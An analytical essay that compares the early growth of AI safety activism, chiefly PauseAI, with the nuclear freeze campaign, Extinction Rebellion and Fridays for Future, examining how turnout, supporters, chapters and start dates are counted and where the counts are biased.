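# AI safety activism measured against the early growth of the nuclear freeze campaign, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future

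## The four movements and how early growth can be compared

AI safety activism is public campaigning and protest aimed mainly at the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its participants usually demand a pause, a freeze or a treaty. *Go mobilize*, an essay on what the protests against genetically modified crops can teach AI campaigners, dates the first public protests over catastrophic AI risk to 2023. Since then, supporters and sceptics have compared the movement with three older ones that grew fast: the American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s and two climate movements that began in 2018, Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion. How its growth compares with theirs depends a good deal on what one counts and when one starts counting.

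### Origins and demands

The freeze campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a defence and disarmament researcher. By 1979 several American peace groups were already calling on the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That December, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if the demand also bound the Soviet Union. She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three of the peace groups published in April 1980. Under a version reprinted in the Heritage Foundation's critique, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, both countries would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*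 that she wanted a goal with wide appeal, which had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

Fridays for Future began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, a fifteen-year-old Swedish schoolgirl, skipped class to sit alone outside the parliament in Stockholm. She wanted the government to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the protest research group Social Change Lab, describes how her protest grew into school strikes around the world.

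Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in the same year. Participedia's *Extinction Rebellion* traces the idea to May 2018, when academics signed a call to action, and the first protest to 17 October, when activists including Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and Simon Bramwell held a sit-in at the headquarters of Greenpeace UK. The group launched publicly on 31 October in Parliament Square, London, with a "Declaration of Rebellion" against the British government, and Thunberg was one of the speakers. The founders wanted government to tell the truth about climate change, to act by 2025 to stop biodiversity loss and greenhouse gas emissions, and to let a citizens' assembly (a panel of ordinary members of the public) lead decisions on climate. Their method was mass civil disobedience, and their stated aim was to mobilise 3.5 percent of the population. According to a much-repeated claim, no government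 has withstood a campaign in which that share of the population actively took part at its peak.

The best-known organisation in AI safety activism is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old Dutchman, launched in the spring of 2023. *Rag tag group* (2023), a news report from that May, dated the launch to a month earlier. On 23 May its volunteers held their first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were sufficiently prepared. By 2026 its demand had become a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty, as described in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026). Fournes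 is PauseAI's chief executive.

AI safety activism extends beyond PauseAI to PauseAI US, a separately run American organisation; Stop AI, a more confrontational group; and individuals such as the hunger strikers of 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that these strikers addressed the AI companies directly, whereas climate hunger strikers had put pressure on governments.

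Wider anti-AI protest is a separate category that covers protest over jobs, copyright, schools, data centres or company power, with or without a demand about advanced AI. One example is Pull the Plug, a British group that Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up in late 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. In December 2026 it organised a London march with Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

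In practice the two categories overlap. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch among the partners for a nationwide American protest on 20 October 2026. Counting everyone at such an event as an AI safety activist gives a much larger movement than counting only those who came because of advanced AI, and organisers don't ask participants why they came.

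### Why people make the comparison

Activists see the older movements as evidence that mass growth is possible. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 account by the organiser of the British chapter, reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and sketches a future in which a million people march in Westminster. The chapter's largest march when the account appeared drew 300 people. At a constant doubling time of seven months, growing from 300 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or almost seven years. The sketch therefore relies on a trigger event (a shock, disclosure or protest after which participation rises suddenly), in this case an AI catastrophe that falls short of ending humanity.

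Both PauseAI accounts are also appeals for money, so the comparison matters to funders. The British chapter was costing about £100,000 a year and had no secured income beyond June 2026. Da Rui and Fournes put the worldwide organisation's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, and Fournes thinks it more than 80 percent likely that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. A funder weighing that forecast would want to know how big comparable movements were at the same age and how much they had to spend. If they were just as small, PauseAI's small crowds are no reason to withhold funding, but if they were far larger on similar budgets, lack of money is probably not PauseAI's main problem.

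Critics find the same history less encouraging. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted by Transformer, expects a popular movement to muddy AI policy with misguided proposals and to tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". The second worry is about a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderates or its cause. Growth figures cannot settle either worry, since both are about what a large movement would do, but they are more relevant to a doubt raised within the movement. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has said its protests are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, AI safety protests should remain smaller than those of the other movements even as public concern rises.

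*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* takes a middle position. It credits Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future with influencing governments, but warns that methods copied from one movement to another do not work, because culture, organisation and history differ. The same caution applies to growth targets copied from another movement.

### What each measure counts

Peak turnout is the largest number of people at one event or on one coordinated day of protest. It is the most familiar measure, but it still needs a counting rule. When PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of several AI companies in February 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the busiest moment. Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. Both numbers may be correct. Coordinated days are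 also hard to compare with single rallies, because a school strike spread over hundreds of towns requires much less travel from each participant than one rally in New York.

A supporter count includes everyone who has signed up, donated or joined a list, whether or not they regularly take part. Da Rui and Fournes describe a community of "thousands of supporters and volunteers" in more than 15 countries, but the largest protest they cite is the same London march of 300. According to the British chapter, PauseAI and Pull the Plug supplied equal numbers of the marchers, so PauseAI's share was about 150. If the list held 3,000 names, comparing that figure with the turnout at a freeze rally would overstate AI safety activism tenfold measured by the whole march, and twentyfold measured by PauseAI's half.

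Sign-ups cannot be converted into march attendance at a fixed rate. Most people on an international list cannot easily get to London, and signing up takes a minute while marching takes a day. The ratio also varies between movements. By June 1982 the freeze campaign had collected more than 2.3 million petition signatures, Wittner reports, and its largest rally had drawn nearly a million people, a ratio of little more than two to one. Turnout can also exceed the organisers' expectations, as it did at Extinction Rebellion's launch.

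The number of active volunteers, meaning people who do regular work for a movement, is probably the best guide to what the movement can sustain, but it is also the figure least often available. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI had no way of tracking participation until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians. They do report about 200 applications to volunteer each month, but the number of active volunteers also depends on how long people stay. The movement would have about 200 such volunteers at any time if the typical newcomer stayed for a month, and about 2,400 if the typical newcomer stayed for a year.

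Counts of local groups show how widely a movement has spread, but a group can be almost any size. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, while other chapters began with a single volunteer handing out flyers. Extinction Rebellion lets anyone who accepts its ten principles act in its name, so its groups are easy to start and hard to compare with the chapters of a more centralised organisation.

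Votes and polls measure how many people agree with a movement, whether or not they have ever met an activist. Freeze supporters put their proposal on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980 and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, four months before the movement held its first national conference. Answering a poll takes even less effort than voting. Only a small group attended PauseAI's first protest, but the press release for it cited a survey in which more than 60 percent of Americans favoured a pause.

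Polls that ask whether people support a measure also differ from most-important-issue polls, which show how prominent an issue is by asking people to name the top problems facing the country. A person can favour a pause when asked but never otherwise think about AI. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a volunteer in Australia recalled a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. Surveys at the time found that four-fifths of the public were concerned about AI's negative effects.

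### The choice of start date

A movement's start date is the day its age is counted from, such as the day of its public launch or first protest. The freeze has several possible start dates. The Call appeared in April 1980, but Time reported that it "attracted scant attention" until the Massachusetts votes that November. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) traces the movement to resistance to nuclear power in the 1970s and treats the New York rally of 12 June 1982 as its culmination.

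The estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen. Assume, purely for illustration, that the movement had 1,000 participants on that date, whichever it was, and a million at the rally. That growth takes almost exactly ten doublings, so the doubling time is the number of months between the start date and the rally divided by ten.

| Start date | Months to the June 1982 rally | Implied doubling time |
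|---|---|---|
| Mid-1975, to include campaigns against nuclear power | 84 | 8.4 months |
| April 1980, publication of the Call | 26 | 2.6 months |
| November 1980, first votes | 19 | 1.9 months |
| March 1981, first national conference | 15 | 1.5 months |

PauseAI UK reports seven months for its own protests. The freeze grew more than twice as fast as those protests if it began with the Call, and somewhat more slowly than them if it began in 1975. If the earlier campaigns already had more than 1,000 participants, the figure in the first row should be even higher.

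Counting from the later dates measures how quickly a new demand can spread through existing organisations, while counting from the earlier one also includes the time it takes to build those organisations. Forsberg could take her proposal to established national peace groups, whereas Meindertsma began with a server on the chat platform Discord. This difference seems to be a reason to include the peace groups' history in the freeze's age, but then the age of AI safety activism should also include the years that researchers and policy advisers spent working on the problem inside laboratories, governments and think tanks. Few of them were protesters, but they supplied arguments, contacts and early recruits.

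The fairest rule is to date each movement from its public launch or first protest: April 1980 for the freeze, August 2018 for Fridays for Future, 31 October 2018 for Extinction Rebellion and April 2023 for PauseAI. Small changes in the start date still matter when a movement is young. Extinction Rebellion was less than six months old by this rule when it occupied sites across central London in April 2019, but about eleven months old counting from the academics' call to action.

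### Selection of successful cases

People remember these three movements because they grew. Most campaigns do not, and few leave a record that could serve as a benchmark. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that each of their own early steps "could have failed", that similar steps commonly do fail in volunteer-led organisations, and that some local groups ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. The freeze could also have failed early. Its leaders were dismayed when enthusiasts forced the early vote in Massachusetts, and after a defeat there the Call might have been forgotten.

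Such cases support Waging Nonviolence's inference that "if a single teenager with a placard can ignite a movement", then growth on that scale is possible. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing about the teenagers with placards who did not start one. The same missing information weakens lists of what successful movements have in common. The article names five ingredients, including charismatic leaders and trigger events, but an ingredient present in every success may also be present in most failures.

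A funder needs to know how likely a movement is to become large, given its size in its third year. The histories show only how large the movements that later became famous were at that stage. Suppose that three of a hundred new campaigns eventually reach mass scale, and that those three and ten others could each draw 10,000 people by their third year. A campaign that passes that mark has a three in thirteen chance of reaching mass scale, while one that misses it has none. Benchmarks taken from successes are therefore better for identifying campaigns that are likely to fail than ones that are likely to succeed. Even a missed benchmark is an unreliable warning when it rests on so few cases, since a fourth success may have started slowly.

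The three movements are also not fully independent of one another. Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion* places the group and Fridays for Future in a single wave of climate activism at the end of the 2010s. The two began within three months of each other, amid the same public alarm about the climate, and had a speaker in common at Extinction Rebellion's London launch. If conditions in 2018 were unusually good for protest, that partly explains why both grew fast, and the second case adds less evidence than one from another decade would.

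## Participation counts for the three earlier movements

The evidence of size differs for each of the three movements. Freeze supporters voted, signed petitions and held one very large march in New York. Extinction Rebellion asked people to risk arrest and form local groups, so the evidence is mostly police figures and sociologists' later count of the groups. Fridays for Future asked schoolchildren to walk out of class on agreed dates, and most of its figures are organisers' estimates of how many did.

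### The nuclear freeze

The first measure of support for the freeze was the Massachusetts vote of November 1980, when the proposal won in 59 of 62 towns. Volunteers had gathered signatures early that year to get it on the ballot, as one organiser recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), a review of a history of the movement, reports that the vote covered three state senate districts and that 59 percent of voters said yes. The percentage is more informative than the town count, because a town counts as a win however narrow the margin. About two voters in five rejected a proposal that carried 95 percent of the towns. The ballot question also proposed moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian uses, which may have attracted some voters more than the freeze did.

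In March 1982, 23 months into the campaign, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings (88 percent) backed a freeze, Wittner reports. Town meetings are assemblies where residents vote on local business in person. The percentage is a poor guide to the number of supporters, since a village meeting counts the same as one in a large town.

The campaign's peak turnout came on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament in New York. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* puts the crowd at 750,000 to 1 million. Wittner gives nearly a million. Cortright's article gives an estimated million in the text and about 750,000 in a photo caption. None of these accounts identifies who counted the crowd or how, so there is no good reason to prefer the higher figure, which is a third larger than the lower one. According to the history on culture-of-peace.info,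 a coalition of 130 organisations arranged the rally, and its theme paired the freeze with spending on human needs, so the turnout cannot be credited to the freeze campaign alone.

The 2.3 million petition signatures went to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. Volunteers had gathered them locally around the country, so the total counts signatures collected over the whole drive.

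Many more Americans could vote on the freeze that autumn. Wisconsin held its referendum in September 1982, and nine more states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties followed in November. The freeze won in all of the ten states except Arizona and in all but three of the localities. Wittner calls this the largest referendum on a single issue in American history, covering about a third of the electorate.

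A third of the national electorate lived where the nuclear freeze was on the ballot. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* says that a third of the electorate "participated in voting" on the freeze, but this would require every eligible voter in those places to have turned out. If 40 percent turned out and 60 percent of those voted yes, then about 13 percent of the national electorate voted on the freeze and about 8 percent voted for it.

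Official endorsements are harder to count. Cortright counts approvals by voters or lawmakers in 29 cities, 800 town meetings and 17 state legislatures. Wittner counts endorsements from more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures as of November 1983. Different dates and counting rules probably explain most of the gap. A council resolution needs only a handful of votes, so both tallies are better evidence of activists' reach into local government than of their numbers.

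The campaign's own organisation was small compared with these numbers. Cortright describes a loosely structured coordinating body with limited staff, an annual conference and a national committee of state and local organisers. Freeze groups had appeared in hundreds of cities and towns. Wittner writes that by mid-1982 the campaign had taken root in three-quarters of US congressional districts, or about 326 of 435. Neither historian gives a figure for the staff or the budget, so a funder cannot learn from their accounts what growth on this scale cost. The accounts do suggest that volunteers and existing organisations, such as churches and unions, did much of the work.

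### Extinction Rebellion's crowds, arrests and supporters

Extinction Rebellion expected a few hundred people at its launch on 31 October 2018, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance, an environmental network. Peace News' *XR bursts into action* reported that more than 1,000 came and that police arrested 15 of them. Sierra Club's *Climate Activists Are Rebelling. Are Politicians Finally Listening?* puts attendance at over 1,500.

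On 17 November the group blocked five bridges over the Thames. The usual figure of 6,000 participants is the group's own estimate, and Peace News and The Independent both reported it as such at the time. In an update from the bridges that day, Extinction Rebellion (2018) reported over 1,000 people on Blackfriars Bridge and over 500 on Southwark Bridge. For the total to reach 6,000, the other three bridges would have needed about 1,500 each. That is possible, especially if people came and went during the roughly six-hour blockade, but 6,000 would then be the total for the day and more than the number present at once. Police made at least 85 arrests.

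Extinction Rebellion's next big protest began on 15 April 2019, when the group was five and a half months old, and lasted 11 days. The Rapid Transition Alliance says only that thousands took part. The only exact figure is for arrests. *A New Climate Movement*, by Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, reports that the Metropolitan Police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people. Accounts that say more than 1,100 people were arrested therefore count some people more than once.

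Arrests are a poor substitute for a crowd count. Saunders and colleagues met many people who had come just to demonstrate and listen to speeches, and the number of arrests also depends on police decisions. Doherty and Heyes noted in *What Now for Extinction Rebellion* that policing had become tougher by the end of the Easter weekend. Extinction Rebellion acknowledged that the crowds had shrunk from their Easter peak by the following Wednesday, so the arrest total could easily have risen while turnout fell.

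ZNetwork's *Support for Extinction Rebellion soars after Easter protests* reports that the number of people signed up to support the group's future demonstrations rose from 10,000 before the protest to 40,000 nine days later. If the growth rate was constant, the number doubled every four and a half days. Donations over the same period came to almost £200,000, more than half of everything the group had raised since January. Most gifts were between £10 and £50. At an average of £25, that would be about 8,000 donations, so most of the 30,000 new supporters probably signed up without donating.

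The second "International Rebellion" began on 7 October 2019, and even the number of countries involved is uncertain. The Rapid Transition Alliance mentions both protests in over 60 countries and actions in about 35, and adds that Extinction Rebellion claimed "rebels" in 156, some of them lone individuals. London police banned the group's protests from 14 October, but activists widely ignored the ban.

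Saunders and colleagues surveyed participants in Extinction Rebellion's April and October 2019 protests in London. Of those surveyed in October, 31.5 percent had taken part in April, 9.2 percent had been at the bridge blockades the previous November, and about 69 percent had some earlier involvement with the group. The share who named fellow members of an organisation as their most important source of information about the protest rose from 6.4 percent in April to 28.1 percent in October. By its first anniversary, Extinction Rebellion had a body of members it could call out again, and it was relying less on friends and social media to bring people to protests.

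In the survey, about 10 percent of participants had never demonstrated before, roughly twice the share at two British climate marches in 2009 and 2010, and around half had been to five or fewer protests. Similarly, court records show that in 94 hearings where the defendant pleaded guilty and the court discussed previous convictions, only two defendants had a relevant one.

Doherty and Heyes got a different impression while handing out survey forms on the first day in April. They spoke to over 600 protesters, and "only a handful, at most" said it was their first demonstration. The two findings could both be right if newcomers arrived later in the protest or were more willing than veterans to return a questionnaire. The researchers received 232 completed questionnaires across both protests, so a tenth of the sample is only about 23 people. The broader finding, that most participants had little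 experience of protest, is better supported than the exact share of beginners.

### The count of chapters

The longest series of counts for Extinction Rebellion is of its local groups, or chapters. Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain (2022), in *Spreading rebellion*, tried to find out where and when each one began. In June 2021 they extracted the details of every chapter shown on the map on the movement's international website. Facebook makes the creation date of a page public, so they used the month each chapter created its Facebook page as its approximate founding date.

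The method has weaknesses, most of which the researchers discuss. A group may meet for months before it sets up a Facebook page. A total of 174 chapters had no page, and the share without one was much higher in South America (58.1 percent) than in Europe (10.5 percent). Sixteen pages had begun under names unrelated to Extinction Rebellion. The researchers dated ten of these from the change of name and dropped the dates of the other six. The data do not include how many people belonged to each chapter or whether it later went dormant. The map listed chapters registered at the time, so any that had closed and disappeared from it would be missing.

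The paper gives the total number of chapters as 1,265 in some places and 1,165 in others. The larger number is correct, because the paper's figures for the six continents (888 in Europe, 158 in North America, 107 in Oceania, 42 in Asia, 39 in Africa and 31 in South America) add up to 1,265, and its percentages only work with that total. The chapters were in 79 countries, but 420 of them, a third, were in the United Kingdom, and 58 percent were within 1,000 kilometres of London.

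Gardner and colleagues divide Extinction Rebellion's growth into five waves. Activists created 10 chapters in October 2018 and 131 in November, and by the end of January 2019 the first wave had produced 277 chapters in 28 countries. The second wave, from February to June, was the largest, with 369 new chapters and a peak in May. The third added 203 between July and September and peaked in August. The fourth added 180 from October 2019 to April 2020, and the fifth added only 46 in the 14 months from May 2020 to June 2021. The monthly average was about 74 new chapters in the second wave, 68 in the third, 26 in the fourth and 3 in the fifth.

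Extinction Rebellion (2019) claimed to have over 800 chapters in more than 70 countries at the end of December 2019. The first three waves alone add up to 849 chapters, so its figure was, if anything, low.

The researchers suggest that the pandemic contributed to the slump from early 2020. It surely did, but the monthly number of new chapters was already falling before lockdowns began, after a small rise in November 2019. Part of the reason may be that many places already had a chapter. Britain gained 158 chapters in the second wave but only 60 in the third, which Gardner and colleagues attribute to saturation, and by June 2021 it averaged more than nine chapters per county. A movement with a group in most towns cannot found many more, however active the existing groups are. The slump therefore shows that Extinction Rebellion had stopped spreading to new places, but not how many people were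 still taking part in existing chapters.

### Protests as a cause of growth

The two biggest surges in new chapters came just after the launch and just after the April 2019 protest. Gardner and colleagues explain them with sociologist Donatella della Porta's theory of "eventful protests". She argues that most protests are routine and change little, but a few intense, "eventful" ones alter the conditions for later activism, because participants come to trust one another, organisations form links, and new tactics and arguments spread. If she is right, a large protest helps a movement grow as well as reflecting its size, and a movement can sometimes produce its own trigger event.

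The evidence for this in the chapter data comes from timing. The researchers compared the dates of eight major protests associated with Extinction Rebellion with the monthly chapter totals. They judged two to be eventful. The first was the Declaration of Rebellion on 31 October 2018, with the civil disobedience that followed it, and the second was the first International Rebellion in April 2019, which took place in at least 34 countries. The other six brought no comparable surge, including the Bushfire Rebellion of January 2020, which reached at least 27 countries.

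Two matches out of eight leave room for other explanations. In October 2018 the United Nations' climate science panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming, and Saunders and colleagues have no doubt that it spurred activism that autumn. In April 2019 Greta Thunberg visited London and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough programme on climate change. The third peak, in August 2019, also fits the theory badly, because the next major protest on the list, a day of action for the Amazon, was on 5 September. Perhaps some people formed groups to prepare for October. The researchers also identify a protest as eventful by the surge that follows it, so an organiser could not use the theory to predict which protest would work.

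The supporter count is stronger evidence because its timing is more precise. Thirty thousand people signed up within nine days, while the April protest was still under way and getting heavy press coverage. Thunberg and Attenborough may have contributed, but it is hard to believe that so many people would have joined Extinction Rebellion in particular that week if its supporters had not been blocking Oxford Circus.

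Extinction Rebellion grew in jumps, so any growth curve fitted to it depends on the period chosen. A doubling time calculated across November 2018 would be far shorter than one calculated over the following two months, although the movement's strategy was the same.

### Fridays for Future

Thunberg was the only striker on the first day, in August 2018. In the week of 30 November, Fridays for Future recorded strikes in 150 cities and 13 countries.

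The first coordinated global strike followed on 15 March 2019, when the movement was nearly seven months old. Fortune (2019) cites organisers who put participation at 1.4 million. *From Sweden to India, school climate strikes have gone global* (Fleming, 2019) gives an estimate of 1.5 million, and *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues) gives more than 1.6 million. These figures are close, but they should not count as independent measurements, since only the organisers could collect reports from so many places at once.

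Fridays for Future relied on local activists to register their own events. By its count, they had registered 359 a week before the March strike and 2,700 by the day itself, and it also accepted reports afterwards. The rapid rise shows how decentralised the strike was. Self-registration also meant that the quality of the data varied from town to town, and that one pupil striking alone could add a city to the list.

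Local estimates could be too low as well as too high. In Truro, in south-west England, the press reported 150 demonstrators, but researchers working with Wahlström and colleagues handed out 260 flyers there, skipping many children too young for their survey, and put the crowd at 300 to 350. Even trained observers could often give only a range, such as the same project's estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 for Florence.

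For the second global strike, on 24 May, organisers told Fortune only that turnout had been higher than in March.

The third was by far the largest. It ran from 20 to 27 September 2019, 13 months after Thunberg's first protest. The climate campaign group 350.org published a provisional total on the last day, in *Over six million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019), and later raised it in *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). Much of the increase came from Italy, where the count rose from over 1 million to 1.5 million. The final list has 1.4 million for Germany and 350,000 for the United Kingdom. *Protest for a future II*, by De Moor, Uba and colleagues, reports 6,000 protests in 185 countries. Many cities held more than one demonstration during the week, so the total counts attendances, and someone who marched on both Fridays is counted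 twice.

Counts of the same crowd can differ widely, as they did in Berlin on 20 September. The Berlin Spectator's *Germany masses demand action for climate protection* (2019) reports that organisers claimed 270,000 people at the Brandenburg Gate, while police counted close to 100,000. Clean Energy Wire, a news service that covers German energy policy, found media estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 and no official figure for the country as a whole. De Moor and colleagues recorded attendance as a range of 100,000 to 270,000.

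If organisers everywhere had overestimated by the same factor of 2.7, the German total would fall to about 520,000 and the world total to 2.8 million. There is no evidence that they did, but even 2.8 million is well above the highest estimate for March. Organisers would have had to exaggerate nearly five times as much in September as in March for there to have been no growth between the two strikes. The movement clearly grew over those six months, though nobody can say exactly how much.

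In Germany the organisers' figures rose from 300,000 in March to 1.4 million in September, also a nearly fivefold increase. Britain has no national total for March to compare with September's 350,000, because researchers covered only Truro and Manchester, where they estimated 800 people. DW put the London crowd in September at around 100,000.

Some of the September growth came from expanding beyond school students, which the movement could do only once. The organisers had addressed mainly school students in March but called on adults to join them in September. Among the German protesters surveyed, the share aged 14 to 19 fell from 52 percent to 22 percent, and only 30 percent of adults at the September events had been to a Fridays for Future protest before.

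Fridays for Future also brought in many people with no experience of protest. In March about 38 percent of the school students surveyed across 13 European cities had never demonstrated before, ranging from 23 percent in Brussels to 51 percent in Bremen. Earlier research had found that first-timers made up about 10 percent of participants at demonstrations in general. Age partly explains the difference, since a fifteen-year-old has had few chances to demonstrate. For the same reason, the students' figure can't be fairly compared with the one for Extinction Rebellion's protests, where 10 percent of participants were first-timers and the average age was 41.

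### After the peaks

Anything measured from a peak will look like decline, so the fairest comparisons use the same place, the same kind of event and, where possible, the same source for the count. For the freeze, a good comparison is between the New York demonstrations held during the United Nations special sessions on disarmament in 1982 and 1988. Only 60,000 people demonstrated in 1988, according to the International Disarmament Institute. That is 6 to 8 percent of the 1982 crowd. Historians disagree about when the decline began. Wittner points to a rapid drop in media coverage after 1983 and says that the movement dwindled and was out of sight by the late 1980s. Cortright accepts that the freeze campaign lost some momentum after the 1984 election but thinks others have overstated its decline, since membership of allied groups such as the Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy kept rising.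 Both could be right if supporters were moving from the campaign into established organisations, which need fewer people on the streets.

Fridays for Future's own records, which count strikes by week from Monday to Sunday, show strikes in 3,964 cities in the week of 20 September 2019 and in 2,312 in the week of 29 November, when the fourth global strike took place. In April 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, the number of cities was 542, and that September it recovered only to 943. The fall had begun before the pandemic, as it had for Extinction Rebellion's chapters. The number of countries fell less steeply, from 182 at the peak to 116 in September 2022, which suggests that the movement kept a few activists in most of the countries it had reached but lost the crowds.

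The German counts cover a longer period. Organisers counted 75,000 people across the country in September 2024, according to DW's *Fridays for Future protests draw 75,000 in Germany* (2024). That was about 5 percent of their own figure for September 2019. In Berlin, around 20,000 people joined the climate strike before the 2021 election. Police estimated 2,000 to 3,000 at the protest before the February 2025 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*.

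The ages in the table run from each movement's public launch or first protest.

| Movement | Date | Age in months | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | November 1980 | 7 | Won in 59 of 62 Massachusetts towns; 59 percent of voters | Wittner; Cortright |
| Freeze | March 1982 | 23 | Won in 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings | Wittner |
| Freeze | 12 June 1982 | 26 | 750,000 to 1 million at New York rally | International Disarmament Institute |
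| Freeze | June 1982 | 26 | More than 2.3 million petition signatures | Wittner |
| Freeze | September to November 1982 | 29 to 31 | Won in 9 of 10 states; referendums covered a third of the electorate | Wittner |
| Freeze | 1988 | About 98 | 60,000 at New York rally | International Disarmament Institute |
| Extinction Rebellion | 31 October 2018 | 0 | 1,000 to 1,500 at launch | Peace News; Sierra Club |
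| Extinction Rebellion | 17 November 2018 | Under 1 | 6,000 on five bridges (organisers) | Peace News |
| Extinction Rebellion | November 2018 | 1 | 131 new chapters | Gardner and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion | April 2019 | 6 | 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people | Saunders and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion | 24 April 2019 | 6 | 40,000 registered supporters, up from 10,000 (organisers) | ZNetwork |
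| Extinction Rebellion | February to June 2019 | 3 to 8 | 369 new chapters | Gardner and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion | July to September 2019 | 8 to 11 | 203 new chapters | Gardner and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion | October 2019 | 11 to 12 | Protests in 35 to 60 countries | Rapid Transition Alliance |
| Extinction Rebellion | October 2019 to April 2020 | 11 to 18 | 180 new chapters | Gardner and colleagues |
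| Extinction Rebellion | May 2020 to June 2021 | 18 to 32 | 46 new chapters | Gardner and colleagues |
| Fridays for Future | August 2018 | 0 | 1 striker | De Moor and colleagues |
| Fridays for Future | Week of 30 November 2018 | 3 | Strikes in 150 cities | Fridays for Future |
| Fridays for Future | 15 March 2019 | 7 | 1.4 to 1.6 million worldwide | Fortune; Wahlström and colleagues |
| Fridays for Future | 15 March 2019 | 7 | 300,000 in Germany (organisers) | De Moor and colleagues |
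| Fridays for Future | 24 May 2019 | 9 | More than in March (organisers) | Fortune |
| Fridays for Future | 20 September 2019 | 13 | Berlin: 270,000 (organisers), close to 100,000 (police) | The Berlin Spectator |
| Fridays for Future | 20 to 27 September 2019 | 13 | 7.6 million worldwide; 1.4 million in Germany; 350,000 in the UK (organisers) | *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* |
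| Fridays for Future | Week of 29 November 2019 | 15 | Strikes in 2,312 cities | Fridays for Future |
| Fridays for Future | Week of 25 September 2020 | 25 | Strikes in 943 cities | Fridays for Future |
| Fridays for Future | September 2024 | 73 | 75,000 in Germany (organisers) | DW |
| Fridays for Future | February 2025 | 78 | 2,000 to 3,000 in Berlin (police) | Clean Energy Wire |

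## Participation counts for AI safety activism, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the participation figures for AI safety activism come from organisers or reporters, whereas police, historians and sociologists supplied at least some of the figures for the earlier movements. This hardly matters for the first two years, when crowds were small enough for anyone present to count. It matters more in 2026, when marches grew to hundreds of people and PauseAI began holding them jointly with groups that had other demands. Turnout is also a poor measure of actions such as the 2025 hunger strikes, which needed only a few people.

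### Protests from 2023 to 2025

A handful of people took part in PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023. Two people attended its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that he was the only person there besides the organiser, fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart.

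The movement held a coordinated day of protest on 21 October 2023. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, published the day before, announced events at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) confirms that the protests took place and advertises another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, the site of a government summit on AI. Neither source gives attendance figures. The list of locations shows that PauseAI and its collaborators could find organisers in six countries within about six months of PauseAI's launch. If each event had drawn 20 people, roughly the size of British protests at the time, total attendance would have been 140.

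The longest run of figures for one country comes from PauseAI UK. In 2026, a commenter put its turnout at about 20 in both November 2023 and May 2024, and noted a dip in February 2025. Miller, who was running the British chapter largely by himself at the time of the February protest, replied that he had been busy that month and had put far less work than usual into organising it. In his experience, attendance always depends heavily on the work put into an event. If so, the counts reflect the organisers' effort as well as the public's concern. The dip contradicts his statement in a press release from PauseAI (2026) that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

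In June 2025 the British chapter protested at Google DeepMind again. More than 100 people registered. The same commenter estimated that about 75 came but also used a figure of 40, and Transformer reported a few dozen. PauseAI held its first conference in London that month, for about 60 volunteers from around the world, and the British chapter has described using conferences to recruit people for a protest held around the same time. If most of the 60 joined the protest, local supporters could have been a minority of the crowd.

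### Counting coalition marches

The march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 was much larger, but it was a joint event. PauseAI reported a turnout of more than 300 in its press release, in line with Transformer's estimate. Miller considers the figure highly uncertain because the crowd was too big to see all at once.

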